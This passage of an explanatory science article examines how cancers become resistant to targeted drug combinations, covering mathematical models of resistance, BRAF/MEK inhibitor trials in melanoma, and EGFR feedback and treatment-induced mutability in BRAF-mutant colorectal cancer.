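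These reductions in growth are much milder than they sound. Since nearly as many cancer cells die as divide, a 10% cut in net growth means a cut of less than 1% in the division rate. But many HIV mutations slow the virus by more than 10% of its total rate of multiplication. If resistance slowed cancer cell division as much, many resistant lineages would shrink before treatment began, and the predictions in the table of patients would be too pessimistic.

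### Both drugs at once, or one after the other

Doctors often give targeted drugs one at a time, switching to the next when the cancer grows back. Bozic and colleagues compared this with giving two drugs at once, again in a lesion of a billion cells.

| | Both drugs at once | Drug 2 after relapse on drug 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cross-resistance mutation | 99.9% eradicated | 0% eradicated |
| One cross-resistance mutation | 26% eradicated | 0% eradicated |

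When treatment starts, about 13,000 cells already resist drug 1. They multiply until the lesion has a billion cells again, and by then thousands of them also resist drug 2. Switching to drug 2 then is like treating a new tumour with a single drug. If a single mutation can cause resistance to both drugs, 74% of lesions would have come back whether the drugs were given together or one after the other. In the remaining 26%, the resistance that caused the relapse developed while the patient was taking drug 1 alone.

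That comparison assumes that doctors wait for a relapse. Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, studied switching to the second drug before then. Evolutionary rescue happens when a shrinking population recovers because some of its members have adapted in time. A tumour is most vulnerable when the first drug has shrunk it to its smallest size, because the few remaining cells may include none that resist the second drug. Patil and colleagues found that the best time to switch is close to this minimum, and that switching slightly too late is usually better than switching too early. Three small trials are testing the idea, including one that began in 2024 and uses targeted drugs against metastatic breast cancer.

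Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, used simulations to explain why switching early to a second drug can fail. The first drug kills cells that resist only the second, but if the switch comes before all of these cells are gone, the remaining ones survive and regrow. With the switch at the best time, the tumour died out in 99% of simulations in which no cell resisted the second drug, but in at most 6% of those in which any did.

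In practice, doctors cannot tell when the tumour has reached its minimum size. It may be too small to appear on a scan, and they can recognise the turning point only after the cancer has begun to grow again. In the simulations, the tumour still died out more than 90% of the time when the switch came after the population had grown to 10% above its minimum, and about 80% of the time after 150% growth. But a tumour that has shrunk to a thousand cells could grow by 150% many times over before a scan would find it.

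Dabi and colleagues also compared the well-timed switch with giving both drugs at once. Without cross-resistance, the combination worked better, even when each drug killed only 45% of sensitive cells per division cycle in the combination and 90% in sequence. The result changed when they allowed mutations that gave partial resistance to both drugs. In one comparison, each drug killed 80% of sensitive cells per cycle in sequence, but only 40% in the combination, to keep the total dose the same. A cross-resistance mutation halved these effects. The sequence eradicated 63% of the simulated tumours and the combination 10%.

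Their formula for cell survival shows why. A fifth of the cells die in each cycle even without treatment. A partly resistant cell leaves an average of 1.02 surviving daughters per cycle under two half-strength drugs, so its descendants slowly multiply, but only 0.96 under one full-strength drug, so they slowly die out. Cells completely resistant to the first drug also outgrow the partly resistant ones during the first phase, and the second drug can then kill the completely resistant cells.

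The advantage of the sequence therefore depends heavily on the lower doses in the combination. If patients could take both drugs at full strength, the same partly resistant cell would leave only 0.58 daughters per cycle. And if the mutation gives nearly complete resistance to both drugs, as Bozic and colleagues assumed, the sequence usually fails too. The simulated tumours also had only about a million cells, and resistance did not slow cell growth. Patil and colleagues assumed that resistance cuts net growth by more than half, which gives the first drug more time to remove cells resistant to the second. Their model left out cross-resistance, which an earlier version of the paper, *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer*, lists as a topic for future study.

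### How far the result depends on the assumptions

*eLife* published the reviewers' questions with the 2013 paper. One was whether growth rates from melanoma could apply to other cancers, since 14 of the 22 patients had cancers of the pancreas, colon or rectum. Bozic and colleagues replied that their formulas can use rates from any cancer, and that their conclusions held for division times from one to 14 days.

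This is a strong answer for cross-resistance. A higher death rate means more divisions and more mutants, but each mutant is less likely to leave lasting descendants, and the two effects cancel. The expected number of lasting lineages before treatment is *M* × *u* × *n*₁₂, whatever the growth rates. The answer is weaker for independent drugs, where a division time of one day raised the failure rate to 37%. The good prospects of patients in the last column of the table therefore depend on a rate of cell turnover that nobody had measured in their tumours.

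The reviewers also asked about the structure of a solid tumour. In the model, all cells grow at the same rate, wherever they are, and growth never slows. In a real tumour, cells far from a blood vessel may get too little oxygen and too little of the drug. Bozic and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but did not estimate its effect. If growth slows because more cells die, a large tumour will have gone through more divisions than the model assumes and will contain more resistant cells.

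A third question concerned cancer stem cells, the cells that can regrow a whole tumour. If only one cancer cell in a thousand can do this, resistance is about a thousand times less likely, because only mutations in those cells count. Bozic and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why a single targeted drug, imatinib, works so well against chronic myeloid leukaemia. In solid tumours, stem cells usually make up more than 5% of the cancer cells, and sometimes close to 100%. Even at 5%, a patient with 10¹¹ cancer cells would have five billion stem cells, and one cross-resistance mutation would still make failure almost certain.

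The model's most doubtful assumption is that cells become resistant only through changes to single DNA letters. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes* (Bhattacharya, Bukkuri and colleagues, 2026) lists several other sources of heritable differences between cancer cells, including extra copies of genes, rearranged chromosomes and lasting changes in which genes are active. The paper calls a population's capacity to produce such differences its evolvability. In the paper's model, resistance increases gradually, and a population with higher evolvability gains it faster but grows more slowly.

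One simulation combined a targeted drug with chemotherapy in three populations of cancer cells. The first had low evolvability, the second had high evolvability, and the third became more evolvable when treatment put the cells under stress. At full doses, the combination eradicated all three. At half doses, it eradicated only the population with constantly high evolvability, which seems to have been weakened by producing so much variation. The population that raised its evolvability only under treatment avoided most of this harm and survived.

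The results differ between doses because, at full doses, the two drugs together kill sensitive cells at a rate of 0.47 per time step, well above the maximum growth rate of 0.28. At half doses, the kill rate is 0.235, which is below the maximum growth rate. The full-dose result may be too favourable to the combination, because the model assumes that gaining resistance to one drug slightly reduces resistance to the other. The model also leaves out cells that change type under treatment, which Bhattacharya and colleagues name as a limitation.

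The formulas from 2013 give an idea of how much such changes could matter, because they depend on how often a division produces a doubly resistant cell, whatever the mechanism. Suppose a heritable change in gene activity protected a cell from both drugs and arose once in a million divisions. It would have the same effect as 1,000 possible cross-resistance mutations. A metastasis of only a million cells, far too small to see on a scan, would then have a 26% chance of eradication, the same as a lesion of a billion cells with one possible cross-resistance mutation.

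Bozic and colleagues doubted that independent drugs would be easy to find. An increased supply of growth factors, the molecules that switch on growth signals, can let cancer cells survive several drugs that block different signalling pathways. Changes in several genes, including those for pumps that expel drugs, can also protect cells against many drugs at once. Bozic and colleagues suggested that the two drugs may need different chemical structures as well as different targets. They also suggested that their mathematical formulas could help design a laboratory test for cross-resistance, for use before a combination reaches patients.

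## Melanoma: BRAF and MEK inhibitors and their shared escape routes

Since 2014, doctors have treated many melanomas with two drugs that block BRAF and MEK, neighbouring proteins in the same signalling pathway. Adding the second drug delays relapse and lengthens life. Even so, about half of patients die or see their cancer grow again within roughly a year. The cancer often regrows because a single kind of change in its cells restores the signal despite both drugs.

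### The RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK chain

About half of skin melanomas have a mutation in BRAF, which belongs to the following signalling pathway:

1. A growth factor binds to a receptor on the cell surface, and the receptor switches on RAS, a protein on the inside of the cell membrane.
2. RAS draws RAF proteins to the membrane, where they join in pairs and become active. There are three of them, called ARAF, BRAF and CRAF.
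3. RAF switches on MEK by attaching a phosphate group to it.
4. MEK switches on ERK in the same way, and ERK makes the cell grow and divide.

Mutated BRAF needs neither RAS nor a partner, so it activates MEK all the time. BRAF inhibitors such as dabrafenib, encorafenib and vemurafenib block the mutated protein while it is unpaired. According to *Current State of Melanoma Therapy and Next Steps*, this works because most of these melanomas have little active RAS. If a cell acquires a mutation that switches RAS on, BRAF forms pairs, and the partner without a drug attached can still pass on the signal.

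*Combination Therapies to Inhibit the RAF/MEK/ERK Pathway in Melanoma* reports, from more than 100 samples, that in about two thirds of patients who relapse on a BRAF inhibitor, the cancer has acquired a genetic change that reactivates the RAF/MEK/ERK chain. MEK comes after RAF in this chain, so a MEK inhibitor (trametinib, cobimetinib or binimetinib) should stop much of the signal that gets past the BRAF inhibitor.

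BRAF and MEK inhibitors both reduce the activity of ERK. Suppose that a cell needs a fifth of its usual signal to divide, and that each drug lets a tenth through. Under one drug, a cell survives if it doubles the signal entering the chain. Under both, only a hundredth gets through, so the cell needs twenty times the signal. That is harder to achieve, but the cell can do it with more of the same change, such as extra BRAF, and doesn't need a different one. If the second drug blocked an unrelated protein that the cell also needed, no amount of extra BRAF would help against it.

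### What the MEK inhibitor adds

Four large randomised trials compared a pair of drugs with a BRAF inhibitor alone. The COMBI-d and COMBI-v results in the table come from *Treatment of Advanced Metastatic Melanoma* and *Significance of BRAF Kinase Inhibitors for Melanoma Treatment*, and the coBRIM results come from *Molecular Targeting of the BRAF Proto-Oncogene/Mitogen-Activated Protein Kinase (MAPK) Pathway across Cancers*. The COLUMBUS results come from Dummer, Deng and colleagues (2026), *Exploratory Analysis of Biomarkers and Treatment Outcomes from the COLUMBUS Study*.

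| Trial | Combination | Single drug | Patients | Median progression-free survival, months | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMBI-d | Dabrafenib and trametinib | Dabrafenib | 423 | 11.0 v 8.8 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| COMBI-v | Dabrafenib and trametinib | Vemurafenib | 704 | 11.4 v 7.3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| coBRIM | Vemurafenib and cobimetinib | Vemurafenib | 495 | 12.3 v 7.2 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
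| COLUMBUS, part 1 | Encorafenib and binimetinib | Vemurafenib | 383 | 14.9 v 7.3 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Only COMBI-d and coBRIM gave both arms the same BRAF inhibitor. The COLUMBUS result looks the most impressive partly because the trial replaced vemurafenib with a better drug. *Clinical Implications of Acquired BRAF Inhibitors Resistance in Melanoma* reports a median of 9.6 months for a third arm that took encorafenib alone. The second part of COLUMBUS gave encorafenib at the same dose with and without binimetinib, and *Braf-Mutant Melanomas* reports medians of 12.9 and 9.2 months. So the MEK inhibitor itself adds about two to five months to the median.

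The combination also lengthens life. In the COMBI-d trial, median survival was 25.1 months on the combination and 18.7 months on dabrafenib alone. Patients on both drugs reported less pain and a better quality of life.

Unusually for a cancer combination, the second drug removes some side effects of the first. In healthy skin cells, where BRAF is normal, a BRAF inhibitor can increase signalling through the chain instead of blocking it, which causes new skin cancers in some patients. A MEK inhibitor counteracts this increase. *Systemic Therapy of Metastatic Melanoma* reports fewer secondary skin cancers with the combination in COMBI-d, although 52% of patients on it had fevers. In COMBI-v, severe side effects were about equally common in both arms. Patients in the first part of COLUMBUS took a higher dose of encorafenib with binimetinib (450 mg a day) than without it (300 mg). Excessive toxicity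 is therefore not the main reason this combination fails.

### The patients who stay free of progression

*Five-year outcomes with dabrafenib plus trametinib in metastatic melanoma* (Robert, Grob and colleagues, 2019) pooled the 563 patients who took both drugs in the COMBI-d and COMBI-v trials. An estimated 21% were free of progression after four years and 19% after five, which means few patients relapsed in the fifth year. About a third were still alive after five years. COLUMBUS has the longest follow-up of any large trial. According to OncLive's *Encorafenib Plus Binimetinib for BRAF-Mutated Metastatic Melanoma* (2023), around 21% of patients on that combination remained free of progression after seven years, compared with about 6% on vemurafenib alone.

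These patients tended to start with less cancer. One sign of this is a normal blood level of lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue and many fast-growing tumours release. *A Retrospective Analysis of Dabrafenib and/or Dabrafenib Plus Trametinib Combination* reports that 31% of patients with normal LDH and metastases in fewer than three organs were free of progression at five years. *BRAF Gene and Melanoma* gives a figure of 8% for patients with raised LDH.

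The multiplication argument predicts that patients with a small tumour burden will do better, but it isn't the only explanation for their better outcomes. A raised LDH level can also reflect a more aggressive cancer. ESMO's *Five year outcomes with combination targeted therapy in metastatic melanoma* lists both lower tumour burden and less aggressive biology among the features of patients who did well.

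The immune system may also contribute. Dummer and colleagues measured the activity of two genes that immune cells use to kill other cells. The hazard ratio for progression or death with the combination, compared with vemurafenib, was 0.32 when activity in the tumour was high and 0.64 when it was low. They made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and they present the results as hypotheses. If the finding holds up, some of the lasting responses depend on immune attack as well as the two drugs, and extra signalling through BRAF would not necessarily overcome that attack.

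Long-term control is not a cure either. All visible tumours disappeared in 109 of the 563 patients, but only 49% of those 109 were free of progression at five years. OncLive reports that doctors hesitate to stop the drugs even in patients who have done well on them for years, because there is little evidence on what happens after stopping.

Patients do better when the visible cancer is removed first, but many still relapse. In the COMBI-AD trial, patients took dabrafenib and trametinib after surgeons had removed all the melanoma they could find. After three years, 58% were alive without a relapse, compared with 39% on placebo. The drugs therefore prevented or delayed about a third of the relapses and deaths expected by then. No group took only one of the drugs, so the trial cannot show how much the second one contributed.

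### What relapsed tumours contain

To find out how a melanoma became resistant, researchers compare tumour samples from before treatment and after relapse. *MAP kinase pathway alterations in BRAF-mutant melanoma patients with acquired resistance* (Wagle, Van Allen and colleagues, 2013) reports a possible cause in three of five patients who had relapsed on both drugs. One had a mutation in MEK2, one of the two forms of MEK. Another had extra copies of the BRAF gene (amplification), and the third had a shortened form of the BRAF protein.

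Two larger series followed. *Tunable-Combinatorial Mechanisms of Acquired Resistance Limit the Efficacy of BRAF/MEK Cotargeting* (Moriceau, Hugo and colleagues, 2015) analysed 28 relapsed tumours from 15 patients. Eight tumours had amplified BRAF and five had a RAS mutation. Other researchers analysed 11 tumours from ten patients, most of whom had relapsed early. Four tumours had amplified BRAF, three had a RAS mutation and three had a MEK mutation. One tumour had both a RAS and a MEK mutation.

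Some of these changes defeat both drugs more easily than others:

- **Amplified BRAF** was present in 12 of the 39 tumours (31%), compared with 13% of 140 tumours that had relapsed on a BRAF inhibitor alone. In the laboratory, a very large number of copies was enough to defeat both drugs. A moderate number gave only partial protection unless the cell also had a MEK mutation.
- **MEK mutations** vary. Two of the 11 tumours in the second series had a particular MEK2 mutation that let cells multiply under both drugs. The equivalent mutation in MEK1 did not.
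- **RAS mutations** were present in eight of the 39 tumours (21%). A RAS mutation gets past the BRAF inhibitor, but cells may need more of the mutated protein to withstand the MEK inhibitor as well. Moriceau and colleagues grew cells with an NRAS mutation under both drugs, and the survivors made more NRAS. When the researchers reduced the amount of NRAS, the drugs worked again.
- **Shortened BRAF** usually defeats only the BRAF inhibitor. *Targeted Therapy in Melanoma and Mechanisms of Resistance* puts it at 13–30% of melanomas that resist BRAF inhibitors, but none of the 11 tumours had it. The MEK inhibitor seems to close off most of this route.

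Altogether, up to 22 of the 39 tumours (56%) had a change in BRAF, RAS or MEK that could weaken both drugs. The share among all patients who relapse could be quite different, because the series are small, some patients contributed several tumours, and one series consisted mostly of early relapses.

The remaining relapses are harder to explain. Nine of the 28 tumours that Moriceau and colleagues studied had none of the known resistance changes, and *Dissecting Mechanisms of Melanoma Resistance to BRAF and MEK Inhibitors* reports that almost 40% of relapsed melanomas have no defined resistance mutation. Phenotypic plasticity may account for many of these relapses. In *Melanoma subpopulations that rapidly escape MAPK pathway inhibition incur DNA damage*, 3% of the cells in one melanoma cell line and 6% in another kept dividing under dabrafenib and trametinib, which is far too many for rare mutations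 to explain.

### Adding the second drug after the first has failed

If resistance to the two drugs were independent, a MEK inhibitor should work equally well before and after a BRAF inhibitor has failed. The BRIM7 trial gave vemurafenib and cobimetinib to 66 patients whose cancer had recently grown on vemurafenib and to 63 who had never taken a BRAF inhibitor. According to *Novel melanoma therapy*, tumours shrank substantially in 15% of the first group and 87% of the second. Median progression-free survival was 2.8 and 13.7 months, respectively.

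The poor result in BRIM7 may be due as much to a weak second drug as to cross-resistance, because MEK inhibitors do little by themselves. In an earlier trial, the MEK inhibitor binimetinib alone shrank tumours in only 20% of patients with a BRAF mutation, not much more than the 15% in BRIM7.

Experiments with cells give clearer evidence. Moriceau and colleagues took melanoma cells that were already resistant to vemurafenib and treated them with vemurafenib and the MEK inhibitor selumetinib. These cells became resistant to the pair much faster than cells that had never been exposed to either drug, by increasing the BRAF change they already had. Cells with amplified BRAF gained more copies of the gene, and cells with shortened BRAF made more of the shortened protein.

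Some of the resistance existed before treatment. In one untreated cell line, about 4% of the copies of the MEK1 gene carried a mutation, and cells with that mutation took over several of the populations the researchers grew under both drugs.

### Extra gene copies on circles of DNA

Amplification can make a cell resistant by degrees, unlike the mutations in the 22-patient model, where a cell either resisted a drug or did not. A cell with more copies of BRAF makes more of the protein, until the dose is too low to block it all. A higher dose can restore control in the laboratory, but a cell with still more copies can survive that dose too. Moriceau and colleagues found tumours with 74 and 88 copies of mutated BRAF, and one of their cell lines reached more than 160. At these levels, BRAF pairs with CRAF and activates it, which sends a signal down the chain despite both drugs.

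Extra copies can form inside a chromosome or on small circles of DNA outside the chromosomes, called extrachromosomal DNA. When a cell divides, it gives each daughter a full set of chromosomes, but it has no mechanism for dividing the circles evenly. Suppose a cell copies its 20 circles before dividing, and each of the 40 goes to either daughter at random. About one division in 12 will give one daughter 26 or more. By comparison, a particular letter of DNA changes about once in a billion divisions. The first circle may be a rare accident, but after that the copy number can rise quickly, because the drug keeps killing the cells with too few.

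The number of gene copies can therefore change with the dose. *DNA damage response pathway is a promising therapeutic target* describes colon cancer cells treated with methotrexate, a chemotherapy drug. Higher doses and longer treatment produced DNA circles carrying the gene for the drug's target. When the researchers removed the drug, the circles disappeared and the cells became sensitive to it again. The review *Extrachromosomal DNA* reports that BRAF inhibitors, with or without a MEK inhibitor, can also promote BRAF amplification on such circles in metastatic melanoma.

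Too much BRAF can harm the cell once the drugs are gone. When Moriceau and colleagues removed both drugs from their most resistant cells, ERK activity surged and most of the cells stopped growing or died. This suggested that a pause in treatment might shrink resistant tumours. In colorectal cancer cells with amplified BRAF, however, a pause mainly restored sensitivity. *MEK1/2 inhibitor withdrawal reverses acquired resistance driven by BRAFV600E amplification* found that such cells began to respond to selumetinib again after two and a half weeks without it, and regained full sensitivity after about twelve.

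Patients have benefited much less from stopping. Moriceau and colleagues examined scans of people who had stopped both drugs after a relapse and found that a few tumours shrank, but saw no general remission. In the series of 11 tumours, eight patients stopped treatment after their cancer grew, and none of their tumours shrank. A tumour contains many kinds of cell, and the drugs leave the body more gradually than they leave a laboratory dish.

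### Immunotherapy first

The immunotherapy drugs nivolumab and ipilimumab block two proteins that restrain immune cells, so the immune cells attack the cancer more strongly. This does not depend on blocking the RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK chain. *A new B-Raf inhibitor combo for advanced melanoma* (Barysch, Mangana and Dummer, 2018) cites a trial in which this pair shrank tumours in 58% of patients and made all visible tumours disappear in 19%.

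Targeted drugs often shrink melanomas quickly, so using them first could leave the immune system with less cancer to deal with. The randomised EBIN trial tested this by giving some patients encorafenib and binimetinib before nivolumab and ipilimumab, while the others started immunotherapy immediately. According to *Braf-Mutant Melanomas*, giving the targeted drugs first did not significantly improve progression-free survival. OncLive describes BRAF and MEK inhibitors as an option for patients whose immunotherapy has already failed.

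## Colorectal cancer: cells that switch signalling routes under treatment

About one in ten metastatic colorectal cancers (cancers of the colon or rectum) have the same BRAF mutation as many melanomas, yet BRAF inhibitors do little against them on their own. Vemurafenib shrinks 60–80% of melanomas with the mutation, but it shrank the tumours of only one of 19 patients with colorectal cancer, according to Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues (2012) in *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling*. *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer* describes a trial of vemurafenib in BRAF-mutated cancers other than melanoma, in which it shrank 42% of lung cancers but had no effect on colorectal cancers. The drug blocks mutated BRAF in colorectal cancer cells, but within hours the cells restart the growth signal by another route, without needing a new mutation.

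### How the signal restarts

In January 2012, two research groups traced the problem to EGFR (epidermal growth factor receptor), one of the receptors that start the RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK chain. Prahallad and colleagues (2012), in *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, silenced the genes for signalling enzymes in colon cancer cells, looking for one whose loss would make vemurafenib work, and found that silencing EGFR did. Drugs that block EGFR, such as the antibody cetuximab, had the same effect in cell cultures and animals. Melanoma cells normally have little EGFR, and giving them more was enough to make them resistant to vemurafenib.

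Corcoran and colleagues tracked ERK activity in cancer cells treated with vemurafenib. In melanoma cells, it fell and stayed low. In colorectal cancer cells, it also fell, but began to recover within three to six hours and reached 25–50% of its original level within a day. The drug reduced the number of melanoma cells but only slowed the growth in the number of colorectal cancer cells. Rare mutants could not have caused such a fast recovery, because if one cell in a million were resistant and its descendants doubled every day, they would need about 20 days to match the original population.

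The explanation is a feedback loop:

1. Mutated BRAF keeps ERK highly active, and high ERK activity restrains signalling through EGFR.
2. A BRAF inhibitor lowers ERK activity, which releases this restraint.
3. EGFR switches on RAS.
4. RAS activates CRAF and pairs of RAF proteins, which pass the signal to MEK despite the drug.

The two groups disagreed about the second step. Prahallad and colleagues found that EGFR became more active after treatment. Corcoran and colleagues saw no such increase in the first 48 hours. In their cells, EGFR was active from the start but activated RAS effectively only after vemurafenib lowered ERK activity. They suspected that the earlier restraint came from Sprouty proteins, which can stop receptors from activating RAS and which cells make only while ERK is active. *Mitogen-Inducible Gene-6 Mediates Feedback Inhibition from Mutated BRAF* lists other candidates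 and suggests that several restraints may operate together.

On either version, blocking EGFR should help. Corcoran and colleagues found that blocking EGFR kept ERK activity down in the colorectal cancer cells, while blocking other active receptors, including MET and IGF1R, did not. They then implanted tumours from two human colorectal cancer cell lines in mice. Vemurafenib alone slowed one kind of tumour slightly and had no significant effect on the other. Adding the EGFR inhibitor erlotinib shrank most of the tumours over three weeks. Erlotinib alone did no better than vemurafenib alone.

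The two drugs work well only together, which makes the combination vulnerable to resistance. The multiplication argument assumes that a cell that resists drug A still dies from drug B. Here, a cell that resists the EGFR inhibitor faces only a BRAF inhibitor, which barely works alone, and a cell that resists the BRAF inhibitor faces only an EGFR inhibitor. The two chances of resistance therefore add up instead of multiplying, and the pair protects against resistance mutations no better than one good drug. If one cell in a million resists each drug, about two in a million survive the pair. A tumour of 10¹⁰ cells would contain about 20,000 such cells, compared with an expected 0.01 if each drug worked fully on its own.

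### Blocking BRAF and EGFR together

The laboratory findings led to a treatment that lengthens life. The BEACON trial enrolled 665 patients with BRAF-mutated metastatic colorectal cancer that had grown despite one or two earlier treatments. It compared the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib plus cetuximab, with or without the MEK inhibitor binimetinib, against cetuximab plus chemotherapy. The BREAKWATER trial tested encorafenib and cetuximab with chemotherapy as a first treatment.

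The BEACON results in the table come from *BRAF-mutant microsatellite-stable rectal cancer with acquired KRAS mutation leading to drug resistance*, which reports an interim analysis after a median of 7.8 months. The BREAKWATER results come from *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025*.

| Trial | Treatment | Median survival, months | Hazard ratio for death, compared with control |
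|---|---|---|---|
| BEACON | Encorafenib and cetuximab | 8.4 | 0.60 |
| BEACON | Encorafenib, cetuximab and binimetinib | 9.0 | 0.52 |
| BEACON | Control: cetuximab and chemotherapy | 5.4 | |
| BREAKWATER | Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy | 30.3 | 0.49 |
| BREAKWATER | Control: chemotherapy, with or without bevacizumab | 15.1 | |

*EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* reports that in the BEACON trial, tumours shrank substantially in 26% of patients given encorafenib, binimetinib and cetuximab, and in 2% of the control group, who received cetuximab with chemotherapy. Both groups received cetuximab, so it cannot explain the difference alone. Replacing chemotherapy with encorafenib made cetuximab useful. Binimetinib added little to median survival, and regulators in the United States and the European Union approved encorafenib and cetuximab without it.

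BREAKWATER's first report, *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, gives response rates of 60.9% with the targeted drugs and 40.0% without them. The rate with the targeted drugs later rose to 65.7%. Median progression-free survival was 12.8 months with the targeted drugs and 7.1 months in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.53. Serious side effects were only slightly more common with the targeted drugs (37.7% compared with 34.6%), so toxicity does not explain why the cancer eventually grows again.

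Patients in both of these arms received chemotherapy, so the gain comes mainly from encorafenib and cetuximab. The trial provides less evidence about how much chemotherapy adds to these two drugs. A third arm received the two drugs alone, but it closed after 158 patients, according to *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference*, and the main analysis compared the other two arms.

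Comparing the two trials does not settle the question either. Median survival with encorafenib and cetuximab was 8.4 months in BEACON and, with chemotherapy added, 30.3 months in BREAKWATER, but median survival in the control groups also differed, at 5.4 and 15.1 months. Much of the gap must come from treating patients earlier in their illness. There is still a good reason to add chemotherapy, which doesn't work by blocking the RAS–RAF–MEK–ERK chain, so a mutation that restarts the chain may not protect a cell from it.

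### Several resistance mutations in one patient

Tumours release fragments of DNA into the blood, which can come from any metastasis. *Molecular profiling of BRAF-V600E-mutant metastatic colorectal cancer* (Kopetz, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) compared blood samples from about 320 BEACON patients, taken before treatment and at its end. The table shows how often the second sample contained a change that was missing from the first.

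| Change | Encorafenib and cetuximab | The same drugs with binimetinib |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS mutation | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| NRAS mutation | 37.3% | 25.5% |
| MEK1 mutation | 16.1% | 3.7% |
| Extra copies of MET | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| Any of these, in patients with none at the start | 61.8% | 58.3% |
| Two or more new changes | 41.1% | 34.8% |

In the control group, only 6.8% of patients had any of these changes and none had two or more. The changes are therefore specific to treatment that blocks BRAF.

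KRAS and NRAS are two forms of RAS. A mutation that keeps RAS switched on lets the cell keep signalling despite the BRAF inhibitor, as in melanoma. The cell also no longer needs EGFR to activate RAS, so a single mutation can make it resistant to both drugs. Extra copies of MET have a similar effect, because MET is another receptor that can activate RAS.

Closing one escape route can help very little, as the effect of binimetinib shows. Most of the MEK1 mutations still left MEK dependent on RAF and sensitive to MEK inhibitors such as binimetinib. Adding the drug cut their frequency by about three quarters, but the share of patients with at least one of the four changes hardly fell. Extra copies of KRAS and BRAF were slightly more common with binimetinib.

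Each new change was usually present in only a minority of the tumour DNA. Several resistant subclones were probably growing side by side, although a blood test cannot show whether two mutations come from the same cell. The same pattern appeared in HIV under weak treatment. It suggests that colorectal cancers have many easy ways to escape these drugs.

Some patients' tumours seem to acquire these changes more easily than others. Among patients who had none of the four changes before taking encorafenib and cetuximab, 38% still had none at the end. If new changes arose independently and at the same rate in every patient, about 25% would have had two or more, but 41% did. Part of the excess may reflect larger tumour burdens in some patients. Tumours also differ in how stable their DNA is. Among patients treated with encorafenib and cetuximab, with or without binimetinib, the odds of gaining extra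 copies of MET were 4.3 times as high if the tumour had a mutation in TP53, a gene that helps cells respond to DNA damage.

A change that first appears in the second sample may have been present before treatment. The blood test could detect a mutation only if at least one DNA fragment in 10,000 carried it, so a tumour of 10¹⁰ cells could contain a million cells with a KRAS mutation and still test negative. By the formula used for the 22 patients, a tumour of that size would start treatment with an average of about 3,000 cells carrying any given letter change, so many of the mutations probably existed before treatment began.

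The four changes also do not account for every relapse, since the cancer grew in patients who acquired none of them. Patients who acquired at least one died at 1.64 times the rate of those who did not. Kopetz and colleagues had no blood samples from the months in between, so they could not tell whether the changes came before the tumours began to grow.

### Drugs that raise the mutation rate

The treatment may cause some of the mutations. Bacteria under stress can temporarily mutate faster, which raises the chance that one of them will acquire a useful change. In *Adaptive mutability of colorectal cancers in response to targeted therapies*, Russo, Crisafulli and colleagues (2019) reported a similar response in colorectal cancer cells treated with drugs that block EGFR and BRAF.

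The treated cells made less of the proteins for two accurate kinds of DNA repair: mismatch repair, which corrects letters that the cell has copied wrongly, and homologous recombination, which mends broken DNA by using an intact copy as a template. *Switching off DNA repair* (Fahrer, 2020) reports that the cells also made more of the enzymes that copy DNA less accurately. The treated cells accumulated DNA damage, and the length of short repeated sequences in their DNA began to change, a typical sign of failing mismatch repair. Levels of mismatch repair proteins also fell in human tumours growing in mice and in samples from patients on treatment.

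These results showed that repair had become less accurate, but not how much faster resistance would arise. Russo, Pompei and colleagues set out to measure this in *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate* (2022) by adapting the experiment that Luria and Delbrück had used on bacteria. They grew each of two colorectal cancer cell lines in 1,920 small wells until every well held about 20,000 cells. They then treated one line continuously with cetuximab and the other with cetuximab plus the BRAF inhibitor dabrafenib.

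A few wells produced resistant colonies within four weeks. The researchers attributed these to mutants present before treatment. In most of the other wells, nearly all the cells died, leaving only drug-tolerant persisters. After ten weeks or more, resistant colonies appeared in some of these wells too. The researchers used the share of wells with early colonies to calculate the mutation rate before treatment, and the share with late colonies to calculate the rate in persisters.

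The persisters became resistant at 7 to 50 times the daily rate of untreated cells. The increase per division must be even larger, because only 0.2–2.5% of persisters were slowly copying their DNA. The researchers estimated that, at the normal rate, a single well would typically have taken more than 100 to 1,000 weeks to produce a resistant colony.

This is good evidence that survivors in a dish become resistant faster than ordinary mutation would allow. It is weaker evidence about the accuracy of DNA copying, because the test counts every lasting route to resistance, including extra gene copies. It also assumes that late colonies did not come from slow-growing mutants present from the start, and the researchers' simulations suggested that such an origin was unlikely.

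Evidence from patients is less clear. Kopetz and colleagues found that patients on encorafenib and cetuximab acquired new DNA changes at about 1.5 times the monthly rate of the control group, or 1.7 times when binimetinib was added. Some patients acquired more than 20 a month. They also had more mutations of a type that researchers associate with DNA damage from reactive oxygen. But an effective drug makes resistant subclones grow until their mutations become detectable, so the count can rise even if the mutation rate does not. The control group also received cetuximab, so the comparison could understate a real effect.

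Russo and colleagues acknowledge a study that found only a small effect on the total number of mutations in protein-coding genes. They reply that the increase is temporary and affects few cells, and that already resistant subclones can hide it when they take over the tumour. This is plausible, but it limits the claim. If a relapse grew from one persister, all its cells should carry the extra mutations that persister acquired. A small effect suggests that persisters acquire few of them, or that many relapses start from cells that were resistant before treatment. It is also unclear whether less accurate repair directly helps persisters survive the drug or only makes them more varied, a question raised in *Emerging Insights into Targeted Therapy-Tolerant Persister Cells in Cancer*.

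A mutation rate that rises under treatment would undermine the calculation for the 22 patients, which assumed a constant rate. If every cell mutated seven times faster once treatment began, the 26% chance of eradicating a billion cells despite one possible cross-resistance mutation would fall to about 4%. At 50 times the normal rate, it would be almost zero. These figures overstate the danger, because Russo and colleagues measured the increase only in persisters, which are far fewer than the cells in the model. The effect would be greater where a cell needs two new mutations to become resistant, because if each arises 7 to 50 times faster, the pair becomes 49 to 2,500 times more likely over the same short period.

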